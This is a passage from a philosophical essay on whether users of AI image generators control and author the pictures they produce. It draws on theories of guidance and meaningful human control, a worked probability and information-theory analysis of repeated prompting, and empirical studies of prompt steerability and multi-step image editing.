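Frankfurt started from purposive behaviour, which adjusts to compensate for forces that would throw it off course. Some purposive behaviour is not action. For example, a mechanism widens our pupils when the light fades, but we do not guide it. A movement is an action when the person guides it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this idea against theories like Davidson's and quotes Frankfurt's best-known example. A car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never touches anything. The driver is still guiding the car, because the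 driver was prepared to intervene and "was in a position to do so more or less effectively".

Frankfurt's account gives the user of an image generator a better argument than Davidson's or Anscombe's does. Frankfurt did not require the driver to supply the force that moves the car, so it need not matter that the model supplies the pixels. He also didn't measure guidance by how often the driver intervened. If the organiser had been happy with the first heron but had been ready to fix any faults, they could claim to have guided the picture as much as someone who made fifty changes.

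Being ready to intervene is easy, but Frankfurt also required being able to intervene effectively. Redrawing meets this requirement poorly. It is like coasting downhill in a car whose steering wheel is disconnected. A driver who dislikes the car's course can only go back to the top of the hill and set off in another car, which can't be steered either. After enough runs, one of the cars ends up at the pier. The driver has guided the series of runs by deciding when to stop, but hasn't guided any car to the pier. Rewording the prompt gives a person somewhat more control, since it resembles choosing a different slope.

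Revising is more like steering with a wheel that is loose but works. When the organiser replaced the third leg with water, the model still determined what the water looked like, but the organiser could have marked the water and tried again without starting over.

Even then, the user guides the process between pictures and normally just waits while each one forms. The model's refining of the noise may be purposive in Frankfurt's sense. If so, it resembles the widening of the pupil, because a mechanism makes the adjustments rather than the person.

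Another worry is that Frankfurt's driver controls the car but has not designed the road. Consider an editor who has the authority and skill to change any sentence of a novel, reads it with full attention and changes nothing. The editor was ready and able to intervene, but still didn't write the book. Guidance therefore seems to be a better reason to hold someone answerable for a work than to call them its author. A user with good editing tools and time to use them can hardly say that the third leg had nothing to do with them, but it doesn't follow that the two good legs are their work.

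### Getting what one wanted in the wrong way

Suppose the organiser wants the heron to look lonely and writes "lonely" in the prompt, but a software fault stops the word from reaching the model. By chance, the random noise leads to a bird with a drooping head, alone at the end of the pier. The organiser wanted a lonely heron, acted on that wish and got one, but it seems wrong to say that they made the heron look lonely.

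Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber realises that letting go would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson took another example from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The climber's causal chain goes wrong before he acts, whereas the gunman's goes wrong afterwards, as it does in the lonely heron case.

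Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a wish to cause an action. Di Nucci thinks examples where a wish causes behavior in the wrong way trouble us because the person lacks control, and he takes this as a reason to start from control instead of causes. He admits that this does not automatically follow, since a theory might explain our intuitions about control in another way.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser (1994) tried to repair the causal theory. On their account, a person does something intentionally only if a plan suitably guides them, and events must either unfold roughly as their evidence suggested or display a reliable skill. The method must also be reliable, in a way that depends on the person's own control over whether they succeed. Di Nucci argues that deviant examples still meet these conditions. But the account explains what is wrong with the lonely heron. The organiser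 expected the word to have some effect, and it had none. The drooping head displayed no skill with prompts, and the same method would usually have failed.

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd treats repeatability as central to control. Roughly, a person has control to the extent that they would succeed in what they intend across a large and suitably varied range of circumstances, not only in the one that occurred. For a picture, the circumstances would include different seeds and small changes of wording. They should also include different aims, such as whether the organiser would have got a cheerful heron if they had wanted one.

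We can't answer these questions from one output. If the bird's head droops in ninety of a hundred images, each made with a different seed, when the prompt contains "lonely", and in only five when it doesn't, the organiser has considerable control over the bird's mood. If it droops in five either way, the organiser who got a drooping head was lucky. We apply the same standard to a beginner who hits the bull's-eye with their first dart, because one hit doesn't show that they can aim.

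A user can also succeed reliably without controlling any single attempt. If a feature has probability *p* of appearing in each new picture, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in twenty chance of success, at least one of sixty attempts will succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Someone who keeps rolling a die until it shows a six gets a six just as reliably, without controlling how the die lands on any roll. This is real but limited control, provided the person decided what to look for before seeing it.

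It also quickly becomes impractical as the number of wanted features grows. Suppose the organiser wants three features, each with a one in twenty chance of appearing and none affecting the others. A single picture will have all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If the organiser can instead revise one feature at a time and keep what is already right, each takes about twenty attempts on average, or sixty altogether. Keeping the good parts therefore matters more than making many attempts, although real systems are messier because features depend on one another and revising one region can spoil the next.

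A person can still claim authorship of a result that depended partly on luck. Abraham Zapruder filmed President Kennedy's assassination by chance, but he chose how to frame the motorcade, and that framing would have worked just as well if nothing had happened.

### Whose mechanism is the model?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of control specifically for moral responsibility, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A person has what they call guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it is the person's own and responds to reasons.

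A mechanism here is the process that produces the behaviour, usually the person's own deliberation. It responds to reasons, in the required sense, if it recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones, and would lead the person to act differently in at least some situation where there was good reason to. It need not respond perfectly, since people who ignore good reasons are often to blame. The process becomes the person's own when they come to see themselves as someone whose choices affect the world, and as a fair target for praise and blame because of those choices. A device that a scientist secretly planted in someone's brain could respond to reasons well and still not be that person's own in this sense.

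In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Taylor (2010) disputes Fischer and Ravizza's theory. According to Taylor, they hold that guidance control is sufficient for direct responsibility, meaning responsibility that does not derive from something the person did earlier.

The organiser clearly had guidance control over publishing the poster. The decision came from their own deliberation, and they would presumably have held the poster back if the illustrator had written a day earlier. It is less clear where the model fits in. The simplest answer is that it belongs to the world the organiser acts on, like the officer's torpedo, and is not part of the mechanism. For consequences in the world, Fischer and Ravizza also require the path from the person's movement to the result to be sensitive to what the person does, so that a different movement would have led to a different result. By this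 test the organiser controlled the species of the bird, since typing "pelican" would have produced a pelican. They did not control the bend of the neck while they were only prompting, because nothing they could type would reliably have changed it in the way they wanted.

Someone might instead count the model as part of the mechanism, as an extension of the user's own thinking. The model would then have to be the user's own, which is hard to say of a system that a provider trained and can replace overnight. Still, users could make it their own in something like Fischer and Ravizza's sense, by learning its habits and accepting judgement for what it produces. Users who retrain a model on their own drawings have the strongest claim to ownership. The mechanism must also respond to reasons. A model responds to wording, and some systems refuse certain requests, but the provider largely determined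 which considerations would trigger a refusal. If the model is a mechanism with an owner, the provider has at least as good a claim to it as the user.

It seems better to treat the model as external to the user and ask how well its output responds to the user's reasons. Writers on automated systems have developed this idea into two conditions, tracking and tracing. But no test of this sort can settle authorship on its own, since a photocopier responds almost perfectly to what its operator does, and using one doesn't make anyone an author.

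### The patron and the painter

A patron asks a painter for a heron playing a double bass on a pier at dusk. The patron rejects seven sketches, accepts the eighth and has the painter remove a stray leg. Nobody would call the patron the painter. The user of an image generator does much the same, so it seems the user did not make the picture either. Copyright officials and courts have used this comparison, but whether it holds depends on why the patron is not the painter.

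One explanation is that the painter is an agent. The painter had views about how a heron's neck should bend, could have argued or refused, and chose one line over another for reasons. The painter gets the credit because the choices were the painter's. Davidson supports this explanation in a footnote. If Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford on purpose, nobody would conclude that Jones shot Clifford, though we might or might not say that Jones killed him. But if Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, Jones broke the window. The accordion effect extends easily through a bat and a ball, but less easily through another person's decision. If the model is more like the bat than like Smith, the patron comparison fails, and the user made the picture. This would also explain why nobody thinks of photographers as patrons, since a camera is not an agent.

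It is debatable whether the model is more like the bat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour through goal-directed activity, such as that of a spider Frankfurt discusses, to intentional action and finally the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. A plain image model is perhaps on the spider's level or below it. A system that plans a poster, compares its own drafts and discards the weak ones is harder to place. If the patron comparison depends on agency, the user's claim weakens as systems become more like agents, even if the user types the same words and receives the same picture. That result is odd, though someone who thinks the comparison depends on agency can accept it.

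The other explanation is that the patron did not settle how the picture would look. On this explanation, it doesn't matter whether another agent did. An artist who has lost the use of her hands might dictate every stroke to an assistant. The picture is hers, even though the assistant is an agent who could walk out at any moment. Anscombe's director also works entirely through other people. Someone else might search a beach until he finds a piece of driftwood shaped exactly like a heron. He gets no credit for shaping the wood, even though no other agent shaped it.

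These two examples favour the second explanation. Someone who works through an intermediary with a mind can still be the author if the instructions leave the intermediary nothing to decide. Nor does the nearest person become the author just because the intermediary has no mind. When a patron doesn't earn the credit for a painting, it goes to the painter, who is an agent. With a model, there may be no one to credit. Neither explanation easily accounts for the failure of Daniel Druet's claim to Maurizio Cattelan's wax figures, because Druet was an agent and made many of the decisions about form.

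So the commissioning argument also applies to users who only describe a picture and choose among the results. It doesn't remove their other responsibilities, since Jones is to blame for Clifford's death without having fired, and a patron who orders an insulting portrait must answer for the insult. The argument weakens as the user decides more of the picture's form. A patron who repaints the heron's neck has painted that neck, and a user who draws the neck and has the model follow the line can claim nearly the same.

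## Must the person's reasons shape the work as it develops?

The idea that a system's output should respond to human reasons comes largely from a debate in the 2010s between campaigners and governments over weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement. There was wide agreement that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had worked out in detail what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a definition.

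They denied that having a person "in the loop" is enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to influence much. They extended Fischer and Ravizza's concept of guidance control from a person's own deliberation to the machines people act through, and arrived at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It must be the case that the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different, so one match between reasons and behaviour does not show that it meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed never to make a mistake. Most of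 the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was responding to the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. An image generator would fail in the same way if it gave every heron at dusk a drooping head, whether the user had asked for a lonely bird or a cheerful one.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control anything at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, because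 no one person has both kinds of understanding. Something similar may lie behind the illustrator's letter about the heron poster. The provider's engineers may know that the model sometimes produces images close to pictures it learned from, and leave the checking to users. The organiser knows they have to answer for the poster but may never have heard of the problem.

Neither condition specifies whose reasons the system has to track, so they could be a designer's or a legislator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules, not its driver's private interpretation of them. An image generator could therefore be under meaningful human control because it reliably follows its provider's policies, even if it mostly ignores what the user wants. Authorship requires a closer connection between the output and the user's own reasons.

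### Finding out what one wants

People who make pictures often find out what they want by looking at what they have, whereas military commanders should know their target before they launch anything. Suppose the organiser asks for a heron on a pier at dusk, and the fourth picture happens to be mostly black water. They had not thought about the water before, but now they want a poster that is mostly water. That reason did not exist when they typed the prompt, so the model could not have tracked it. If control meant sticking to the original plan, the organiser would lose control by switching to a better idea.

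A system can also follow a plan perfectly when the plan specifies very little. Cao gives the example of a user who asks for a cat in boots and gets one. The picture matches the request, but the model supplied the cat's posture, the kind of boots and the style of drawing, which the request left open. Cao calls this form of tracking "extremely impoverished". Writing more prompts, changing the settings and choosing among many candidates may not improve the tracking if the model's defaults and the interface determine which directions are easy to take.

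We can't tell from one picture whether the user's reasons shaped the work as it developed, since the user may have had no further wishes. But suppose they decide that the cat looks too smug and that its boots should pinch, and they add this to the prompt. If the cats in the next pictures look uncomfortable, a reason the user formed after seeing the first picture has affected the work. If the next ten cats look as smug as before, the user does not control the cat's expression. Cao presents the second outcome as typical. Users can correct the system only by rewording their request, and the pictures may keep returning to the same default style.

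Personalised systems could make this worse through what Cao calls a preference-locking loop. Suppose the organiser has made several posters in muted blue. The system predicts that they will like it again and offers it. They accept because there is nothing wrong with it, and the system records this as further evidence that they like blue. The predictions become more accurate each time, and after a year the organiser has made no decisions about colour. The system has learned that they used to like blue, which is different from responding to a reason for using blue in this poster.

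Engineers could deliberately build part of such a loop. *Human in the Loop for Machine Creativity* (2021) describes adding a network that learns to predict whether a human curator would have chosen a given output. It calls this a first step towards teaching models about artistic context, but notes that curators may be unable to explain their choices, so the network may learn biases the curators don't know they have. Cao accepts that personalisation can also save effort and help people express themselves. Cao does not measure how often the loop occurs.

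### Four conditions

Cao's solution is to stop looking for a fixed intention at the start and to ask whether the user's reasons keep shaping the work while the reasons themselves change. Cao calls this dynamic-reflexive tracking and sets four conditions:

1. The person's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to unexpected results and new material.
2. The person evaluates these changes and accepts or rejects them, instead of passively taking on whatever preferences the outputs suggest. They need not put this into words.
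3. The changed reasons alter later choices and the direction of the work.
4. The person can reject an output in a way that affects what comes next, and can start in a direction the system did not offer.

Cao also keeps a minimal version of tracing, which requires an identifiable person who understands the AI's role, abilities and limits well enough for the task and can answer for the key choices.

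The number of prompts a person enters is not one of the conditions for responsibility. Ines and Marek, for example, might each make a poster for the jazz evening using forty prompts.

Ines first wants a comic bird in a hat. In the sixth picture the pier is almost empty, and she realises that an empty pier suits the concert better than a joke, because the concert is in memory of the town's old bassist. She drops the hat and asks for empty chairs. She rejects three handsome pictures because the heron is looking out at the viewer. The model keeps adding a full moon, so she draws a rough sketch with a high horizon and no moon, and has the model follow it.

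Marek wants a good-looking poster. He varies the wording of his prompt a little each time and keeps whichever looks better, the new picture or the best one so far. The fortieth picture shows a heron under an enormous moon, and he takes it.

Ines meets all four conditions. Her purpose changed because of something in a picture, and she recognised the change and adopted it. From then on, her new purpose governed what she asked for and refused, and when rewording did not remove the moon, she found another way. Marek partly meets the conditions, because he looks carefully and his judgement determines which picture the town sees. But his judgement of one picture has no effect on the next. If he had hated moons, he would have kept a different picture, but he would have chosen it from much the same forty.

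He would have a better case if he had made each new picture by varying the best one so far. His preferences would then have accumulated, as a dog breeder's do, and the final heron might look unlike anything his first prompt would have produced. He might still be unable to say what he was after, but for Cao even a vague sense that "something is wrong here" can count as a reason if it shows consistently in what a person rejects and revises, and remains open to later reflection.

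### Knowing what would be better

Ines could correct the picture because she had a standard to judge it by. Cao cites the philosopher Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues for the view that a person who operates a system is an author only if they are also in charge of judging, evaluating and organising the work. In *The Apt Curation Model* (2026), Rodrigues applies Ernest Sosa's account of skilled performance to texts written with AI. In Sosa's standard example, an archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

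On Rodrigues's model, an AI-assisted text can be apt because of the person's skill in designing it, refining it in dialogue with the system, checking it and fitting the parts together, even though the person did not write the sentences. Rodrigues uses the model to answer the objection that AI systems are so opaque that a good result is just luck.

Rodrigues (2025), in *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing*, describes the necessary knowledge in more detail. A model might produce a paragraph on Kant's categorical imperative with perfect grammar and the correct terminology, but only someone who knows Kant can tell whether its example of a false promise illustrates the principle or subtly misses it. Knowing how to write good prompts would not be enough. Rodrigues compares the user to a composer working with a brilliant pianist who improvises but cannot remember the theme. The composer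 sets the theme, listens, rejects what does not fit and combines the rest.

A real pianist in that position might well ask for some credit, since some of the melodies would be the pianist's. Rodrigues regards a language model as an instrument, like a telescope, so it can't make a rival claim. But that doesn't show that the composer wrote the melodies. Knowing the standards doesn't make someone an author either, because an expert referee may judge the paragraph on Kant better than its author.

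Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, also describes the person as a curator but draws the opposite conclusion, that an AI-generated text has a curator instead of an author, because an author creates a text while a curator discovers one. Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, asks why we should adopt Rodrigues's concept of an author when other concepts might serve other goals better.

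Cao's third condition helps distinguish creating from discovering. Marek found his heron much as someone finds driftwood. Ines's rejections changed what was in the later pictures, so it would be misleading to say she discovered the result. Her standard was also partly her own invention, whereas Rodrigues's philosopher can be wrong about Kant. She needed less expertise than the philosopher, but she did need to apply her standard consistently once she had it.

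### Reasons given afterwards

Suppose Marek hears about the bassist after publishing his poster and tells a reporter that the moon stands for the dead man. Cao anticipates such cases and holds that a reason counts only if it made a difference while the work was developing. Marek would have written the same prompts and made the same choices without this thought, so the thought is an interpretation of the poster, perhaps a good one, but didn't help shape it. If he had thought of the bassist on seeing the fortieth picture and had then revised the water to catch the moonlight, the reason would have shaped the picture from that point on.

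The case is harder if Marek's thought about the bassist came to him at the fortieth picture and was simply why he kept it. The thought made a difference, because without it he would have chosen another picture. Cao's wording covers reasons that affect "choices, rejections, or subsequent direction", which seems to include this one, but Cao also denies that making the final selection settles authorship. A stricter reading of the third condition, on which a reason has to change what the work contains, would avoid the conflict. Marek's thought would explain why he published this picture, but not why it looks as it does.

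Outsiders will often struggle to tell these cases apart. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted systems to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. Engineers can test what a classifier responds to by showing it a husky in the snow. A log of Ines's prompts, however, would show that she asked for a picture without a moon, but not why.

Cao's paper offers questions for creators to ask themselves and does not claim to provide an outside test. The questions are modelled on the ones venture capitalists ask founders. One is what output the creator would reject even if it were visually impressive. Cao warns that an articulate person may answer well without having had control, and that someone who did have control may find it hard to explain. Researchers would need to compare the answers with revision histories and records of what the person rejected. Anyone with the prompt and access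 to the model could test at least one of the questions, which is whether another person who entered a similar prompt would get almost the same work.

An outsider can also examine what a reason is based on. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, a study of trainee mathematics teachers, examined whose reasons determined what went into a lesson plan. It counted reliance on AI as professionally warranted only when the trainee could give a reason that wasn't based on the AI's confidence. "My class hasn't met negative numbers yet" would be such a reason, and a colleague could check it. Ines's reason for wanting an empty pier also draws on more than the model supplied, but nobody can confirm she had it in mind at the time unless she told someone or wrote it down.

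Better records would help show whether the person's reasons shaped the work as it developed. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes describing the role of AI in individual segments of a text under headings that include intent, control and traceability. A note about intent is more convincing if the person wrote it before seeing the result.

At present, readers often have only the creators' word for how a work was made. An AI system called the Perseverance Composition Engine composed *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper about itself. According to its opening note, no single person wrote the material sentence by sentence, but people directed the system through about 500 composition projects, corrected its errors and decided which insights deserved attention. If that is accurate, they worked much as Ines did. The number of projects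 is not enough to establish this, since Marek could also have gone through 500 rounds.

### Photographers and collage artists

Cao's conditions need not be stricter for AI users than for photographers, because Cao mostly writes about what reasons must be capable of doing, and adds that different media call for different amounts of reflection. The man who photographed an arrest with his phone had no series of drafts in which a purpose could develop. He would fail the conditions if they described what must actually happen, and so would most people who take snapshots. But he meets them if his reasons only had to be capable of shaping the photograph, because he could have moved, waited or put the phone away. Unfortunately, the user who asked for a cat in boots may then meet them too, if the model would have responded to complaints the user never made.

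These two people differ mainly in how much of the picture their reasons affected, and how long they took matters little. The man determined the picture's angle and the moment it shows by choosing where to point the phone and when to shoot. The user decided that the picture would show a cat wearing boots.

Collage artists are closer to AI users because they work with material other people made. Someone leafing through old magazines may find a photograph of a diver and abandon the picture they had planned. Cao doesn't object to such influences, and points out that teachers, markets and traditions always shape artists' judgements. So we can't count it against users just because a model supplied the material. But the collage artist decides where the diver goes, and the diver stays there. A user who cuts out three generated herons and arranges them on a page is doing the same thing and should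 get the same credit.

Photographers sometimes work like Marek. A photographer who holds down the shutter for 200 frames and keeps the best-looking one deserves only modest credit for choosing it, although they also pointed the camera.

### What the conditions leave out

Cao calls dynamic-reflexive tracking "an important normative condition" for attributing authorship to a person, but not a sufficient one. A patron who discovers what they want from a painter's sketches, and whose corrections change each new sketch, can meet this condition without being the painter. Cao could answer that the two share the credit, since Cao allows for several authors and asks only how each person's reasons shaped the decisions they get credit for. That seems right, but to work out the shares we would also need to know how much of the picture's form the patron's corrections determined, which the four conditions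 don't measure.

A work can also be shaped by a person's reasons and still be a copy. Suppose Ines had seen the illustrator's print and steered the system towards it, rejecting every heron whose neck bent differently. The result would be a copy even though her reasons had shaped it from beginning to end.

The tracing requirement may, however, be too strict. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that scientists can already be authors of papers they are not answerable for, and that requiring answerability in order to exclude AI systems would substantially change current practice. As one alternative, Levy suggests holding authors responsible only for their own intellectual contribution, which would fit well with Cao's view of shared credit. Outside science, a novelist who loses her memory is still the author of her book, even though she can no longer explain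 or defend it.

A user who fails Cao's conditions may still have to answer for the output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Because that person chose a random method, they cannot blame the coin for the outcome. Marek left the look of his heron largely to chance, and he must still answer the illustrator's letter if the heron resembles her print.

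## How much control does repeated prompting give?

Suppose a picture has ten features, each of which can take one of two equally likely forms: the heron faces left or right, the pier is long or short, and so on. The user wants one particular form of each. If they can only redraw the whole picture, each attempt has a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right (a half multiplied by itself ten times), so they will need 1,024 attempts on average. If they can revise one feature at a time while the others stay the same, each feature takes two attempts on average, and the whole picture takes 20. With thirty features, redrawing would take about a billion attempts on average and revising would take 60.

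Naming a feature in the prompt improves the odds of getting it. Suppose the user can name all ten features and the model gets each one right nine times out of ten. About one picture in three will then be completely right, so redrawing is practical. The user would need a huge number of redraws only for features that the prompt doesn't specify, such as the exact bend of the neck.

Revising loses some of its advantage if it disturbs features that were already right. Suppose each revision has a chance *d* of switching each of the other nine features to its other form, and the user can throw away a bad revision and return to the previous version. A revision is worth keeping only if the new feature comes out right and all the settled ones survive. The average number of attempts is then

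2 × [1 + 1/(1 − *d*) + 1/(1 − *d*)² + … + 1/(1 − *d*)⁹]

If nothing is disturbed, this comes to 20. It rises to about 34 when *d* is one in ten, about 67 when it is one in five, and about 160 when it is three in ten. Users who can't return to an earlier version do much worse. With *d* at one in ten, each revision spoils as much as it repairs once about seven features are right, and the picture stays near that level until the user gets lucky.

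### How much a choice can contribute

A user who has a picture redrawn many times and keeps one result contributes a choice, and information theory limits how much of the picture that choice can settle. The limit is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of *N* results supplies at most log₂ *N* bits, so picking one picture out of 1,024 supplies at most ten bits, just enough to settle ten yes-or-no features.

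Jason Allen entered 624 prompts for his Midjourney image. If each prompt returned four pictures and he picked one from all 2,496, his choice supplied at most about 11.3 bits of information. Doubling the number of pictures would have added only one bit. If each choice instead becomes the starting point for the next four pictures, every round can supply up to two bits, for a maximum of 1,248 over 624 rounds.

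This figure leaves out whatever the wording of the prompts contributed, and it doesn't measure how good the choice was. Tossing a coin between two pictures supplies one bit, and so does Ines's choice between a pier with empty chairs and one without, although she made hers in memory of a dead musician. A photographer who picks one frame out of 36 supplies about five bits, and European judges count that sort of choice towards authorship. A low count therefore shows that the choice settled little of the picture's form, but not that it was uninformed or uncreative. A user who claims the form as a whole needs to point to something else they did.

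Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, used the same theory to estimate the human share of a text. They compare how surprising the text is to a language model with no instructions, *I*(*y*), with how surprising it is once the model has the person's input, *I*(*y*|*x*):

human contribution = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)] / *I*(*y*)

If a poem carries 300 bits of surprise by itself and 120 bits given the instructions, the instructions account for 180 bits, so the human share is 60 per cent. Xie and colleagues had models produce abstracts, news articles, patent summaries and poems from inputs that ranged from a complete draft to a bare title or subject. As they expected, the measured share fell as the input shrank. Human judges also compared pairs of texts and chose the one that owed more to a person. In about 96 per cent of 1,500 comparisons,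 they chose the text with the higher measured share, though the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

The measure tracks where information came from, which is only part of authorship. Someone who pastes in another person's poem and asks for light polishing scores highly without having written any of it. A user who generates a hundred poems and keeps the best gets no credit for choosing it.

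### Can people reach a picture they can see?

When a user doesn't get the picture they wanted, the model may have been unable to make it, or the user may have been unable to steer the model to it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) isolated the second problem. They generated a goal image with a model, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to reproduce it by prompting the same model. They knew the model could make the image because it had just done so.

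The main study covered ten image models, 554 goal images and 277 participants, who had five attempts at each goal and saw every result before rewording the prompt. Other people then judged the results. They rated 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory as reproductions, and would have been "very satisfied" with only 10 per cent. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This figure varied by model, from 51 per cent for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74 per cent for Photon-flash.

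The participants' descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54 per cent of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it. The model was known to be able to make the goal image, so in these cases it had failed to follow a reasonable prompt as well as it could.

Participants did better when judged by the best of their five attempts instead of the last. On an automatic measure of similarity, their best attempt scored 23 per cent higher on average than their first. But the best of several attempts will probably be better than the first by chance alone, so Vafa and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from luck. They gave a language model each participant's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts, the model achieved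 52 per cent of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87 per cent. Much of what feels like learning to steer may therefore come from having more pictures to choose from.

Text was no easier to control. In a smaller study, participants tried to get language models to rewrite a news headline to match a target version, without using words that appeared only in the target. Judges were very satisfied with 17 per cent of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time.

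The test requires more precise control than ordinary work does. A participant had to match one image in all its details, while the organiser of the jazz evening would have been happy with thousands of different herons. The image models also date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones follow instructions better. Still, copyright protects a picture's particular form, which is what the participants found so hard to match.

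Vafa and colleagues also tried a method that didn't require people to reword their prompts. After an initial prompt, the system offered two variations of the current picture, and the participant chose one or kept the current picture. The researchers used machine learning to set how much the variations differed. In a study with 500 participants and an older model, for ordinary pictures, the final image was better than the first in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for people who rewrote their prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large.

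A choice among three options supplies at most about 1.6 bits of information, far less than a rewritten sentence can contain. Choosing helped more because each choice built on the last, so the participants' preferences accumulated.

Users of more recent systems report similar trouble with rewording prompts. In the 2026 study *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, many participants using an ordinary prompting interface kept adding to their prompts without getting closer to what they wanted. One was about 65 per cent satisfied but complained that "it wouldn't let me tweak it further to take it to perfection". Another system helped by drawing out preferences that people found hard to put into words, but some inconsistency remained.

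Prompts are especially weak at controlling degree. *HyperTransport* (2026) describes a method that lets the user set the strength of a style as a number. It measures how closely the strength in the pictures followed the setting, on a scale where 1 means that a higher setting always gave a stronger style. The method scored 0.98 on one image model and 0.89 on another. Prompting scored at most 0.37, because it mostly determined whether the style was present. A user can get a woodcut by asking for one, but asking for a slightly rougher woodcut gives little control over how rough the next picture will be.

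### What revising tools can do now

The most capable systems of 2026 let users revise a picture in ordinary language, and they do this well for the first few steps. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of systems on 100 sequences of eight instructions, with each revision starting from the previous result. An AI judge scored each revision from 0 to 10 on how well it followed its instruction, and again on how well it preserved everything that the instructions so far had not asked to change.

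| System | Following instructions, 1st revision | Following instructions, 8th | Preserving the rest, 1st | Preserving the rest, 4th | Preserving the rest, 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 9.75 | 8.83 | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 9.02 | 7.11 | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 9.73 | 6.38 | 9.60 | 7.69 | 4.52 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext (open model) | 8.29 | 2.13 | 8.77 | 5.08 | 1.76 |

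Chen and colleagues counted a sequence as failed once either score fell below 6 and gave it zero from then on, so the later averages understate the quality of a typical picture. If the surviving sequences followed instructions as well at the end as at the start, roughly one in ten of Nano Banana Pro's sequences and one in five of GPT Image 2's had failed before the eighth revision. A person at work would have noticed the bad revision, undone it and tried again, which the scoring doesn't allow for. But the averages for preserving the rest of the picture fell faster than those for following instructions, so failed sequences can't explain the whole decline.

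Undoing a bad revision doesn't help with damage that builds up through the good ones. For their dataset *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) had Nano Banana Pro revise pictures 100 times in a row. In many runs they asked only for an exact copy of the picture. After roughly five to ten steps the image visibly deteriorated, with noise in places nobody had asked to change, and the model began to fail at simple instructions. In one run, when they asked it to add one apple at a time to a table, it got stuck at seven. For three steps its reasoning summary included an eighth apple that wasn't in the picture, and then it added a whole row. When they asked for a new kind of fruit at each step, it sometimes replaced one already on the table, so that a watermelon appeared where a papaya had been. These unrequested changes are a real example of the disturbance *d* from the illustration.

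A prompt to revise one part of an image can change other parts too. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked an earlier Nano Banana model to change a four-panel comic page one panel at a time. The model re-rendered the whole page every time, and a girl's expression in the top-left panel changed after an instruction about the bottom-left one. The paper attributes this to the model's architecture, which requires it to process and redraw the entire image. It recommends marking the region to be changed and copying everything else back from the earlier version.

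With that safeguard, the rest of the picture can't change, so the user again needs only 20 attempts in the ten-feature example. This is why removing the heron's third leg was easy. But the safeguard works only for features confined to one region. The dusk light falls on the bird, the pier and the water, so a user who wants it warmer has to let the system alter the whole picture. *Agent Banana* (2026) presents another approach, in which an AI agent plans each edit, carries it out with editing tools and checks the result. In one comparison, the agent preserved a sofa cushion that Nano Banana Pro distorted while changing something else.

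These tools are improving quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI released a newer image model than the one in the eight-step test. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes it as better at changing only what the user asked for and at keeping earlier changes through a long conversation. Users can also guide it with sketches. Adele Li, who leads OpenAI's image products, told Axios that the sketch tool and templates were meant to make people more engaged in creating and less passive (*Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, 2026). A sketch also gives the user more control, because it can set the bend of the heron's neck, which no reasonable number of prompts would.

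### Two meanings of "predictable"

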